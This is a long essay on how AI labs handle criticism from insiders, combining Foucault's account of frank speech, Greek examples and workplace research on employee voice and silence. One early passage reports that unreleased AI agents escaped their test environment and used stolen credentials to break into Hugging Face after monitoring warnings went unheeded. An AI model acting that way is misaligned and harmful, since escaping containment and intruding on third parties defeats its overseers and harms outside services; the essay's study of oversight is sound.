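# Criticism from inside AI labs: the institutional conditions that let insiders be heard

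## What counts as effective criticism from inside an AI lab

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. People who work at these companies often learn of a danger before any regulator, customer or journalist does, and some of them object. A manager may fix the problem the same day, or a committee may study the objection, reject it and explain why. Sometimes nobody replies, and sometimes the critic loses their job.

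### Decisions, insiders and outsiders

Insiders criticise decisions at four points in a model's life. The lab first decides whether and how to train the model, then whether staff may use it, for instance to write code or run experiments, before any customer sees it. Later, the lab decides whether to release it to the public. If something goes wrong at any stage, the lab also decides what to disclose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses much the same divisions: research, internal deployment, external deployment, and the handling and disclosure of incidents.

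The steps before release are easy to underrate. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The models were unreleased, so an employee who had saved all objections for the release decision would have raised them too late.

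An insider is anyone with non-public knowledge of a lab's work: a current or former employee, a contractor, or an outside evaluator to whom the lab has given access. Labs' policies differ in whom they cover. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, agents and the "extended workforce", but it directs the last group to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules also appears open to research partners and evaluation organisations. Lawmakers are still debating whom to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) treats whether to cover contractors as a central choice in any whistleblower law, since wider coverage improves accountability but requires companies to build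 more reporting channels.

Outsiders depend on insiders because they can see so little themselves. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most of what the public knows about a developer's practices is what the developer has disclosed, by choice or under a rule. They cite a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on openness. On average, the developers scored 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what they do to reduce them. Even when a company discloses frankly, it controls the timing and the wording. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported six new incidents of concerning model behaviour at OpenAI, which it could do because OpenAI had published them.

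People outside the lab depend almost entirely on insiders to learn about the risks of an unreleased model, because most of them can't run it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They have an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see how they could be wrong about a model that only staff and invited evaluators can use.

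### Four tests

Criticism from an insider is effective when it reaches someone with the authority to act on it, that person weighs it on its merits, the critic gets a reasoned answer, and the critic's career is not harmed. The last condition rules out dismissal and demotion, as well as the less obvious harms that OpenAI's policy lists under retaliation, such as isolating a person or singling them out.

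Criticism can meet some of these tests without meeting others, as a real case shows. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries its account. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The warning reached the right people and got a reply, but the reported reply did not address whether the monitoring was good enough, though the executives may have considered that in private. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for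 raising them, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

The exchange would have failed the tests even if the models had never escaped. This is the main reason to judge criticism by how the lab handles it, not by whether the critic gets their way. Critics can be wrong. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found insiders who think the problem of controlling the strongest models is fixable and others who want the companies to stop training new ones. At least one of those camps is mistaken, and a lab would not become safer by giving way to whichever employee complained last. Critics can also win because they have a friend on the board or threaten to call a reporter, which doesn't show that the lab can recognise a good argument.

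The tests don't require the critic to win, so a lab could keep passing them while politely rejecting every objection. This is a real weakness in a single case, where the best protection is the third test, which requires a reasoned answer to address the facts the critic raised so that other people can check it. Over many cases, the outcomes do become evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that critics are right one time in five. A lab that weighed objections honestly would then reject twenty in a row only about 1% of the time (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012). A long unbroken run of rejections should make people suspect that the lab isn't weighing objections honestly, even if no single rejection does.

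### Four kinds of criticism

Most criticism is *routine disagreement* in meetings, launch reviews and e-mails. The two employees' messages about monitoring belong in this category, although they went to the top of the company. OpenAI's policy favours this route for safety concerns because judging them takes a lot of context. That reasoning seems right, but an ordinary e-mail doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

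*Formal dissent* puts a professional disagreement on the record before a body with authority. The critic thinks a decision is wrong, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Korbak and colleagues came close to this when they wrote to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not to move to models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. But they wrote after OpenAI had dismissed them, for what it called a "breach of trust". A full dissent procedure would have been open to them while they still worked there and would have required the recipients to reply in writing.

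*Internal reporting* is for suspected breaches of a law or a company rule, and reports go to an office that investigates them. According to its *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic has an anonymous channel specifically for potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is Anthropic's safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, partly because the wording on matters like pausing development was loose ("may consider", "as appropriate").

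It is hard to report a breach of a loosely worded rule that left the decision to the company's discretion. How a complaint is handled also depends on whether it concerns a breach or a bad decision. Under OpenAI's policy, a report of misconduct can lead to an investigation with fact-finding and interviews. A safety concern leads to a review of whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this review is explicitly not a formal investigation. The company commits to telling an anonymous critic when the review has ended, but not to explaining the reasons for its outcome.

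*External whistleblowing* means raising concerns with people outside the company, such as regulators or journalists. In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such reports and published its whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Much of the criticism that leaves the labs is now anonymous. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

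The same concern can take all four forms, and some concerns fit none of them well. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. An employee would then have something to report internally but perhaps nothing to take to a regulator. California has since passed SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

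### From noticing to a changed decision

Criticism in any form has to go through five steps to have an effect: someone notices a problem, they speak up, what they say reaches a person or body able to act, that person or body weighs it, and the decision changes.

Some invented numbers show why the steps belong together. Imagine 1,000 safety problems that somebody at a lab is in a position to see. Staff notice 90% of them and speak about half of those they notice. Of the concerns they voice, 80% reach the right person, who weighs 40% on their merits, and half of those weighed lead to a change:

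0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.072

That is 72 changed decisions out of 1,000, although no single step looks disastrous. If the lab can improve only one step, doubling the share of concerns that get a proper weighing, from 0.4 to 0.8, would double the result to 0.144. A campaign that raises the share of people who speak up from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.13. Improving what staff notice, already at 0.9, could never bring it above 0.08. The weakest step has the most room for improvement, and in this example the listener controls that step.

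Unlike the other factors, the last one is not something a lab should want to be 1, because some of the problems people notice will turn out to be smaller than they looked. The right figure depends on how often the critics are right.

Each number is a share of what survived the previous step, so their product is arithmetically correct even if the steps influence one another. Multiplying them does assume that every criticism goes through the steps in order, which isn't always so. A lab may change course because it fears a leak, without having weighed anything. The product also treats all problems alike, though the ones that get lost may be the worst. A more serious problem is assuming that the other numbers will stay the same when one changes.

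People who expect to be ignored stop speaking up. If staff see their colleagues' warnings ignored and the speaking step falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the total falls from 0.072 to 0.043, even if the lab treats the concerns it receives no differently. Conversely, if staff see the lab weighing concerns better and the speaking step rises to 0.7, doubling the weighing step raises the total to 0.20 instead of 0.144. The speak-up campaign may achieve nothing. Before it, 360 concerns reached the right person, who gave 144 of them a proper hearing. Afterwards, 648 arrive. If that person still has time for only 144, the lab still changes only 72 decisions, and several hundred more employees learn that speaking up is pointless.

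### Evidence from hospitals, spaceflight and nuclear power

Most of the quantitative evidence on these steps comes from outside AI. Hospitals, space agencies and nuclear plants have depended for decades on junior staff warning senior staff of danger, and researchers and accident investigators have studied what happened when they did and when they didn't. Fear of a superior or of looking foolish probably affects people in AI labs in much the same way as it affects hospital staff.

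Measurement carries over less well to AI. A hospital can count infections and an engineer can test a seal until it fails, but Bommasani and colleagues describe AI as lacking a rigorous science of evaluation. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. There is also less agreement about the harms. People in a nuclear plant accept that a meltdown is possible, whereas experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes from AI are. Some of those outcomes would be irreversible, so AI labs may not be able to learn slowly from accidents, as aviation did. Both differences matter most at the weighing step, where a critic with a hunch and a manager with a deadline can each be reasonable and there may be no agreed test to settle the question.

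Another difference is that labs pay many of their staff partly in shares, often large amounts of them. An employee who argues for delay may therefore be arguing against their own wealth and that of their colleagues, whereas a nurse who stops an operation has no such stake. How strongly this silences people is uncertain, and owning shares could sometimes encourage criticism, since a catastrophe would also destroy their value.

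Critics inside a lab also have to contend with competition between labs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, said that the two companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, so it won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. That may be correct, but a manager can give the same answer to almost any request for delay, and a critic who knows only their own lab's models has little means of checking it. Even if competitors would go ahead anyway, that would hardly excuse a lab for ignoring a warning.

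## Parrhesia: frank speech and the listener's promise not to punish

The Greek word for telling the truth to the powerful, *parrhesia*, first appears in the plays of Euripides in the fifth century BC and comes from the words for "everything" and "what someone says". Scholars who apply it to the workplace mostly start from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who lectured on it in Paris and Berkeley shortly before his death in 1984. *Discourse and Truth* (1999) is an online text of his six Berkeley lectures, which an editor compiled from tape recordings. Foucault never corrected the text, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single phrase.

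### What makes speech parrhesia

For Foucault, parrhesia has five features. The speaker says everything he has in mind, as directly as he can, and makes it clear that the opinion is his own. He knows that what he says is true. He runs a risk by saying it. He criticises the listener, or confesses his own wrongdoing to someone who can punish him for it. And he speaks out of duty when he could have kept silent, so a confession under torture doesn't count.

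The danger and the criticism together explain why the speaker has to be weaker than the listener. A defendant who incriminates himself at his trial is in danger, but he may not be using parrhesia, because the risk has to come from the truth hurting or angering the person who hears it. That person must therefore be able to do the speaker some harm. A grammar teacher tells children the truth at no risk, and a king generally can't use parrhesia at all, since he has nothing to fear from his subjects. The harm needn't be death. Someone who tells a friend that he is behaving badly may lose the friendship. (Friends are usually equals, so this example fits the rule awkwardly. Presumably what matters is that the friend can withdraw something the speaker values.)

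The requirement of truth is harder to apply in an AI lab. Foucault found no ancient text in which the frank speaker doubts that he is right. The Greeks took a person's moral qualities as proof that he had access to the truth. Ross (2008) finds it odd that Foucault treats truth as simply good here, because his earlier books attacked the idea that truth and power exclude each other. In practice, a researcher who thinks a new model may be dangerous usually has a suspicion and some test results, which courage can't turn into knowledge, so being frank has to include saying how sure they are.

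In his last Paris course, which Harcourt summarises in *Introducing The Courage of Truth*, Foucault compared the frank speaker with the prophet, the sage and the teacher or technician. Technicians risk nothing by passing on what they know: "you do not need courage to teach". He thought that parrhesia no longer existed in pure form in modern society and survived only in combination with other kinds of speech, for instance when scientists' work becomes a criticism of dominant institutions. That fits lab staff rather well. An engineer who reports a test score speaks as a technician, but reporting the same score becomes risky if it means that the company should delay a launch its executives have already announced.

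### The promise and its weakness

A powerful person who wants to hear the truth has to offer the speaker some safety. Foucault finds such an offer in two of Euripides' plays.

In *The Bacchae*, a herdsman brings Pentheus, the king of Thebes, news of women running wild in the service of Dionysus. Messengers with bad news could expect punishment, so he first asks whether he may speak freely or should hold back. Pentheus tells him he has nothing to fear. Foucault calls this a "parrhesiastic contract", in which a ruler who lacks the truth promises not to punish a powerless person for telling it. The ruler's obligation is only moral because it "lacks all institutional foundation", so the herdsman remains vulnerable.

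The order of events makes the herdsman's position worse. He has to speak first, and he can't take his words back. Pentheus has to keep his promise afterwards, when he has heard the news and may be furious about it. No court can enforce the promise, so the herdsman depends on the king's self-control.

Pentheus keeps his promise not to punish the herdsman, but he rejects the herdsman's advice to accept the new god. He calls out his troops instead, and the women later tear him to pieces. Foucault calls Pentheus wise for making the promise, which seems generous, since a listener can keep such a promise and still ignore everything he hears.

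In *Electra*, the listener is the one who suffers. Clytemnestra has killed her husband, and she invites her daughter Electra, who is living much like a slave, to argue freely that the killing was wrong. Electra asks whether her mother will listen first and take revenge later. Clytemnestra says no, and she means it. A few minutes later, Electra and her brother kill her. Foucault describes the contract as a trap for the woman who granted it. Because the promise does not bind the speaker, executives may fear a milder version of this outcome, in which a critic they have protected uses the freedom to build a lawsuit or a newspaper story.

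Where no court enforces the promise, the listener needs some other reason to keep it. The writer Dio Chrysostom imagined a conversation in which the philosopher Diogenes insults Alexander the Great, at one point so badly that the king nearly throws his spear. Diogenes dares Alexander to kill him, but warns that nobody else will tell him the truth. Alexander stays because he values the truths he would lose more than the satisfaction of killing Diogenes. The same challenge would fail if the adviser were easy to replace or the king no longer wanted to hear the truth. Reputation can help too. According to Foucault, most Greek historians judged rulers partly by how they treated their advisers, but reputation restrains a ruler only if other people find out what he did. A lab's written promise not to retaliate is the same kind of contract, though employment law may make it enforceable, which Pentheus's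 promise was not.

### A right to speak, and no protection

Democratic Athens had no king to promise speakers safety, and they were hardly safer there. Citizens had *isegoria*, the equal right to address the assembly, where a herald asked who wished to speak. Critical Legal Thinking's *Parrēsia* (2014), a short guide to Foucault's Paris lectures, sharply distinguishes this right from parrhesia, which only a small elite practised. In *Fearless Speech* (2001), the printed edition of his Berkeley lectures, Foucault acknowledged to a student that women, slaves, foreigners and children were generally excluded from parrhesia. His Paris course of early 1983, *The Government of Self and Others*, sets four conditions for political parrhesia: equal rights of speech, some citizens' influence over the rest, truth and courage. Of these, a constitution can provide equal rights but not truth or courage.

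Foucault notes that no Athenian law protected a frank speaker from retaliation and that the assembly exiled leaders merely for proposing what the majority opposed. Citizens could also vote to send a man away for ten years without charging him with anything, a practice called ostracism. Any citizen could use a procedure called the *graphe paranomon* to prosecute the proposer of a decree for breaking existing law, even after the assembly had approved the decree, and a jury could impose a ruinous fine.

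Matthew Landauer's *Dangerous Counsel* (2019) argues that an Athenian orator stood before the people much as an adviser stood before a tyrant. Officials had to submit to audits, and speakers risked prosecution, but the ordinary citizens who voted in the assembly and sat on juries answered to nobody for their votes. In Thucydides' history, the speaker Diodotus complains that advisers have to answer for their advice but the people who follow it do not. This arrangement rewards flattery. The orator Isocrates told the Athenians that they drove from the platform everyone who didn't support their desires, and that only the most reckless orators and the comic poets still had freedom of speech. He had his own grievances against the democracy, and Foucault warns that most of the surviving texts come from writers who distrusted it.

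On Landauer's account, good character in the listener isn't enough. Foucault mostly looks to the king's character, his self-mastery and his willingness to hear unpleasant things. If the problem is that the listener answers to no one, a listener of ordinary character might behave better if someone could later ask what advice he received and why he rejected it.

Other scholars dispute what parrhesia was. Arlene Saxonhouse, in *Free Speech and Democracy in Ancient Athens* (2006), contrasts it mainly with shame, the respect for other people's opinion that makes us cover ourselves up. For her, parrhesia is the democratic practice of uncovering what one thinks, and danger is less central to it than it is for Foucault. If she is right, a promise not to punish deals with only part of the problem, because an employee may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish in front of colleagues who would never punish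 anyone. Walzer, who writes on the history of rhetoric, doubts Foucault's sharp line between parrhesia and artful speech, citing the letters attributed to Plato about Plato's dealings with the tyrants of Sicily. In practice, a critic can choose the moment and the wording with care and still be frank.

### Can a company organise courage?

Vandekerckhove and Langenberg (2012), in *Can we organize courage?*, ask why employees who have a formal right to object so often stay quiet, and why managers so often ignore those who do object. They start from the claim that real criticism is unexpected. Somebody says "not this", without an agenda and perhaps without an alternative. In a company with several layers, the manager who hears the criticism often has to take it to someone higher up, which is a risk for the manager too. They call this a chain of parrhesia, and it breaks at the first manager who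 keeps quiet. They argue that procedures don't repair the chain, because they only include responses to criticism that their designers foresaw. A company that wants courage must therefore let criticism disorganise it, and then write new procedures, which may in time make it unresponsive to criticism again.

The chain is a real problem. If each of three managers passes on a criticism seven times in ten, only about a third of criticisms reach the top (0.7^3 ≈ 0.34), even if no manager is especially timid. The step about procedures is weaker, because a procedure can specify who has to answer without listing every future criticism in advance. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg themselves compare four sets of guidelines for whistleblowing schemes. Three advise companies to define eligible people and concerns as broadly as possible. The fourth, from a European data-protection working group, restricts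 who may report and advises limiting reports to financial wrongdoing. Such restrictions are a good argument against narrow procedures, but not against procedures in general.

They also hold that what matters in parrhesia is the act of "me saying this". Even if every factual claim in a criticism turns out to be wrong, the hearer still has to acknowledge that someone made it. This is sensible advice for a manager's first reaction, since it makes it harder to dismiss critics over their motives or a form they didn't fill in. But a lab can't decide what to do on this basis, because whether a model can evade its monitors is a question of fact that someone eventually has to check.

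Vandekerckhove and Langenberg give three examples, which they call anecdotal. One is a steel company that had maintained a "rule-free space" for more than two decades, in which employees could raise almost anything with a foreman or higher management. Langenberg interviewed eight people there in 2007, and most said that criticism was part of the culture. One of them complained that information didn't flow freely between divisions, which caused delays. Although the directors sincerely believed that they welcomed criticism, they brushed this complaint aside when she presented her findings and wanted to know who had made it. She refused to say. This is only one board's reaction.

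In another example, which ended better, an employee at a London communications firm said that the chief executive had sexually harassed her, and the firm's only human-resources manager advised her to file a formal grievance. Lawyers and senior staff doubted the employee's credibility. The manager then told the lawyers about crude remarks she had herself heard the chief executive make, and said she would take the matter further, expecting that she might lose her own job. The chief executive left and the manager stayed. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg rightly present this as courage going beyond the rules. But the grievance procedure had already brought the complaint to people who could act on it, and without it the manager's courage might have achieved nothing.

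Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch (2016) argue in *Whistleblowing, Parrhesia and the Contestation of Truth in the Workplace* that whether whistleblowing is parrhesia depends on how a person speaks. When a chairperson declares a meeting open, the words take effect because of the speaker's office, and everyone knows the result in advance. Parrhesia needs no office, and its outcome is unknown. A report through an official channel is closer to the chairperson's declaration, because people judge it by whether the reporter followed the rules. In practice, most whistleblowing combines both kinds of speech.

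Their main case is Guido Strack, a section leader at the European Union's publications office. He believed a contractor was failing to deliver what it had promised. His superiors changed the contract in its favour instead of imposing the agreed penalties. He put the cost at €4 million. In 2001 he told them in person that this was unacceptable and illegal. According to Strack, his boss replied that it was politics and he should keep out of it. The reply didn't address the contract, much as the OpenAI executives who reportedly pointed to release dates didn't answer the question about monitoring. Colleagues then stopped telling him about meetings, and his team had to move away from the rest of the department.

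In July 2002 Strack also reported the matter to the EU's anti-fraud office. It closed the case in 2004 without further action, although it wrote in its report that the publications office had "potentially" misled the committee responsible for contract changes. The European Commission had recently obliged officials to report such misconduct and had promised to protect them from reprisals. By 2005 Strack was in early retirement, at the age of 40. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch rely heavily on his account and say that they aren't trying to settle who was right. Still, the case suggests that a promise backed by an institution can be nearly as weak as Pentheus's.

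For Foucault, speech under compulsion isn't parrhesia. Strack was obliged to report to the anti-fraud office, so his confrontation with his superiors qualifies more clearly than his report does, but that seems a poor reason to value the report less. Weiskopf (2023) offers a better reason to be wary of compulsory reporting, which is that a duty to tell the truth can strengthen an organisation's hold over its staff as well as challenge it.

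Several of these writers think the missing virtue is the listener's. In his last course, Foucault had already said that parrhesia includes, as Harcourt quotes him, "the interlocutor's courage in agreeing to accept the hurtful truth that he hears". Catlaw, Rawlings and Callen took up the idea in *The Courage to Listen* (2014). The reasoning is that frank speech achieves nothing unless somebody accepts it, and that accepting it requires sacrifice. Carvalho (2025), in *Free Speech, Fearless Speech and the Problem of Parrhesia*, says that people who hear an uncomfortable truth have to give up a way of life that otherwise serves them well. An executive might have to give up a launch date or the belief that the company is the careful one.

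Courage can't be the only thing missing, though. Even a brave manager may fail to act because she has forty other messages, no authority over the launch, or no way to judge whether the critic is right. Most people also aren't especially brave, so a company that depends on brave listeners has the same problem as one that depends on brave speakers.

### Does protection destroy parrhesia?

Under Foucault's definition, a person uses parrhesia only if speaking puts them at risk. This creates a paradox for the parrhesiastic contract, the listener's promise not to punish the speaker. The contract is meant to make parrhesia possible, but a fully reliable one would remove the risk, so the speaker would no longer be using parrhesia.

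Foucault partly avoids this problem because he describes the contract as limiting the speaker's risk, and no actual guarantee is perfect. A rule against dismissal can't stop a friend from taking offence or colleagues from going quiet when the critic sits down at lunch. If it could, the only consequence would be that the word "parrhesia" no longer applied. The purpose of the practice was to get the truth to someone who needed it, and the speaker's danger was a drawback. Likewise, it isn't a loss if nurses need less courage to correct surgeons because their hospital has made it safe.

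This reply doesn't fully resolve the paradox. The Greeks took a speaker's courage as a kind of proof of sincerity, and listeners lose that evidence when speaking carries no risk. As a made-up example, suppose 100 employees have a serious concern and another 100 have a trivial or self-serving one. When speaking is dangerous, 20 of the first group and 2 of the second speak. Managers hear 22 concerns, 91% of them serious, but never learn of the other 80 serious ones. When speaking is safe, 90 of the first group and 60 of the second speak. Only 60% of the concerns managers hear are then serious, but they miss just 10 serious ones. Where an overlooked danger could be catastrophic and checking a complaint takes an afternoon, making it safe to speak is clearly better, even though managers must check 150 concerns instead of 22.

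Danger was never a very good test of criticism, because reckless people speak up as well as brave ones. Foucault retells Plutarch's story of the sophist Theocritus, who was executed for joking about a one-eyed king and so risked his life to say nothing worth hearing. Shammas, in *The parrhesia of neo-fascism*, points out that Nazis and fascists also laid claim to parrhesia. Willingness to suffer shows at most that people believe what they are saying. Isocrates' complaint about reckless orators and comic poets suggests that a city that leaves frank speech to the bold may hear it mainly from people like them. Institutions should therefore reduce the risk as far as they can and find other ways to judge what people tell them.

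### What frank speech requires

Four conditions emerge from these arguments. They are conceptual claims drawn from plays, speeches and a few cases, and only evidence from real workplaces can show how much each one matters.

The listener's promise not to punish has to be credible, because the speaker goes first and can't take the words back. Someone other than the listener should be able to enforce the promise, or the listener should lose something they value highly if they break it.

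The listener also needs some willingness to hear bad news, time, enough knowledge to judge the claim, and either the authority to act or a dependable route to someone who has it. If Landauer is right, requiring the listener to account later for what they did with the advice helps a great deal.

Listeners need a way to tell frank speech from flattery and noise. Ancient tests judged the speaker. According to Foucault, Plutarch looked for people whose lives matched their words and whose opinions stayed steady. Galen, a physician of the second century AD, recommended a truth-teller who had no prior ties to the person seeking advice and didn't dine with the powerful. He should also be at least as rich as the person he advised, since a poorer man would have a reason to flatter. Galen's worry applies to anyone whose listener sets their pay, and it is a good argument for outside reviewers. But tests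 of character easily turn into tests of status. In Euripides' *Orestes*, the bad speaker at a trial is a loud outsider whom the city had taken in as a citizen, and the good one is an honest farmer who works his own land. A lab that judged critics this way would listen to its famous scientists and ignore a new contractor with better data. Labs do better to test the claim where they can and treat the critic's record as weaker evidence.

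Finally, the speaker has to take responsibility for the claim by standing behind it, answering questions about it and saying what would show it to be wrong. People who report anonymously give up some of this responsibility in exchange for safety. Taking responsibility shouldn't mean being punished for honest mistakes, or people would speak only when they were certain. One of the guidelines that Vandekerckhove and Langenberg compare, from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, uses a sensible test, which is whether the person honestly believed the information when they disclosed it, whatever their motive.

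## Why insiders stay silent, and what gets them to speak

Researchers call speaking up at work *voice* and withholding a concern *silence*. Much of what they know about silence comes from asking people about times when they kept quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up where they worked.

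The 85% figure comes from forty part-time business students at one university, whom the researchers recruited in four classes with a raffle for a restaurant voucher. The question was whether they had ever held back in their current organisation, so someone who did so once in four years counts the same as someone who does so every week. People now quote the figure as if it described employees in general. *"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, 2026), an appeal for junior AI safety staff to answer a survey, gives it as the share of employees who withheld important information because they feared the social consequences.

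Most people gave more than one reason for staying silent. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on to do their jobs, and 25% thought that speaking up would change nothing. Fear of losing a job or a promotion came only fourth among the consequences they expected, at 22.5%, followed by the fear that somebody else would get hurt or embarrassed, at 20%.

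Milliken and colleagues suggest, in an argument they call speculative, how being labeled a troublemaker harms an employee. Coworkers start to hear the person's ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble. They leave the person out of discussions and stop helping, the person's work gets worse, and the label then looks deserved. If this is right, a rule against dismissal would reassure only some of the study's interviewees.

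### Fear and futility

Most of these people kept quiet because they expected to suffer for speaking or expected it to make no difference. A manager who hears nothing can't tell which reason is responsible, and the two need different remedies.

The best evidence for treating voice and silence as separate behaviors comes from Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan's *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (2021), which combines a meta-analysis of earlier studies with a new survey that followed employees for six months. The correlation between the two was only −0.15, so how often people speak up accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much they hold back. An engineer can complain every week about the testing tools and never mention that a manager cut a safety test short.

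Sherf and colleagues also found that voice was more closely related to people's sense that they could have an impact, while silence was more closely related to a lack of *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning a superior. Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Silence Golden?*, pooled 168 samples with 63,134 employees and found a similar division, with autonomy doing more to explain voice and psychological safety doing more to explain silence. A lab that only removes fear may therefore stop people hiding things without giving them much reason to come forward.

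I wouldn't lean on the division too heavily, and the evidence gives reasons not to.

 

*Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* found that, among health students surveyed in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, those who felt resigned withheld concerns more often, but resignation had no detectable relation to how often they spoke up. Sherf and colleagues' pattern would suggest the reverse. Most of these studies rely on self-reports collected at a single time, so they can't show whether a feeling of futility causes silence or results from it.

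People also stay silent to protect somebody else (prosocial silence) or for selfish reasons. Knoll et al. (2021) tested a questionnaire measuring both motives, along with fear and resignation, on 8,222 people in 33 countries.

### When speaking is worth the risk

A simple rule shows how fear and futility combine. Let *p* be the chance that speaking changes the outcome and *B* the value the employee places on changing it. Let *q* be the chance of retaliation and *L* what the employee would lose. Someone who only weighed these things up would speak when

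p × B > q × L

An employee who would lose $5 million in shares if dismissed, and who sees a 5% chance of being dismissed for speaking up, faces an expected loss of 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000. If speaking up has a 1% chance of changing the company's decision, the employee should do it only if they value that change at more than $25 million. If the chance is 10%, the threshold falls to $2.5 million, even though speaking up is no safer.

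Cutting the chance of retaliation from 5% to 0.5% would lower the threshold by just as much, so neither remedy is better on the arithmetic alone. But a company can promise protection in writing, whereas it can raise *p* only by letting staff see it act on what they say. In the extreme case, neither remedy works alone. When *p* is zero, even perfect protection gives nobody a reason to speak, and writing a careful memo still takes a week.

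The expected loss probably understates how strongly the risk deters an employee from speaking. Suppose the employee has another $1 million in savings and, as economists often assume, cares about proportional changes in wealth (logarithmic utility). A 5% chance of falling from $6 million to $1 million is as bad for them as a certain loss of about $514,000, roughly twice the expected loss.

*B* is unusual because most of the benefit of preventing an AI disaster would go to strangers. An employee who believes that a model could kill thousands of people may value stopping it far above $25 million and speak at almost any odds, while one with a moderate, well-founded doubt may stay silent. A lab that penalizes speaking up will therefore hear mostly from its most alarmed staff, and its managers may conclude that critics are alarmists.

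The rule doesn't account for the fact that several people usually see the same problem. Of the 34 people in Milliken and colleagues' sample who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. Each of them may wait for another to go first. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose *n* people each gain *b* if at least one of them speaks, and anyone who speaks loses *c*. A person who speaks gets b − c for certain. If each of the others stays silent with probability *s*, a person who stays silent gets *b* unless everyone else is silent too, which is worth b(1 − s^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two are equal, so s^(n−1) = c/b, and the chance that nobody speaks is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If *c* is a tenth of *b*, that chance is 1% with two witnesses and nearly 8% with ten.

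In Diekmann's model, one person speaking up is enough. But if managers ignore a lone critic and listen to a group, each colleague who speaks raises *p* for the others, and having ten witnesses is an advantage as long as they know about one another.

The rule also leaves out much of what people feel. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to an expected-utility calculation but note that frightened people remember frightening examples, so they may overestimate the danger. Loyalty can keep people quiet for a boss's sake even when they have nothing to fear for themselves. Duty can make people speak. Foucault's frank speaker tells the truth because he thinks he must, and would do so even if the risk were greater.

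Doubt about one's own judgement may matter most in AI, where the evidence is often thin. An employee who sees only an even chance of being right has to halve the expected benefit of speaking up, and may also expect a worse reception if the concern proves wrong. Psychological safety seems to help. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who studies the subject, describes research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues in several American manufacturing and service companies. They found that a psychologically safe workplace helped people to speak even when they lacked confidence in what they knew.

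### Unspoken rules about bosses

People rarely make such a calculation. Edmondson and James Detert interviewed more than 230 employees at a large multinational technology company about times when they had and hadn't spoken up to someone above them. Many had held back ideas for improving the work as well as bad news. This suggests that their silence wasn't always a reasoned response to danger, since few bosses punish a good suggestion.

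Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, explain employees' silence by five beliefs they take for granted about when speaking up is risky or improper. Employees assume that a boss will take criticism of a process personally, because the boss may have designed it. They think they need solid data or a ready solution before speaking. They believe that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also expect speaking up to harm their careers. Three further studies tested how common such beliefs were and built questionnaires to measure them. The beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other known causes.

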